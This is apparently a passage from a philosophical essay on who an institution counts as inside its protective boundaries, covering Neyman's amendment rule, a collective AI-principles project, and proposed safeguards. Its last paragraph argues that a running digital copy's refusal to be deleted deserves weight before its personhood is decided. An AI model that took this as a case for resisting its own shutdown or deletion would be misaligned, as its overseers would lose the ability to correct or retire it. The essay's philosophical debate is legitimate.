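An institution that can redraw a boundary can redraw it to leave someone out. Neyman's amendment rule gives no vote to small countries, future people or uploads. He also suggests resolving ambiguities through a fair bargain between world powers in proportion to their strength, which would give the weak even less. He does recognize part of the problem, since he would consider it illegitimate today if England had signed a treaty in 1700 giving the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Those powers didn't speak for later generations, and they had no idea what they were giving up.

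Wider participation helps only partly. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes in a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project to write principles for an AI model. He et al. argue that such projects need better ways to tell bad-faith proposals from unpopular but legitimate minority views. A person whom the majority doesn't count will usually depend on such a minority view being heard.

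One safeguard would be to let the institution extend protection freely but narrow it only with the agreement of those who would lose it. This protects people already inside the boundary but not those who have never been inside. Extending protection can also do harm. Protecting every cell would end ordinary medicine, and a company that made a million obedient copies of one mind could use their votes to block any later change.

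A better safeguard is to give weight to a running copy's refusal to be deleted, and to hear its objection before deciding whether it is a person. On the objective view, the copy's advocate could argue that the institution has made a factual mistake about where a boundary lies. On the conventional view, the advocate would have to appeal to the interest the practice is supposed to protect. Neither argument can succeed if the copy must prove that it is a person before it can be heard.
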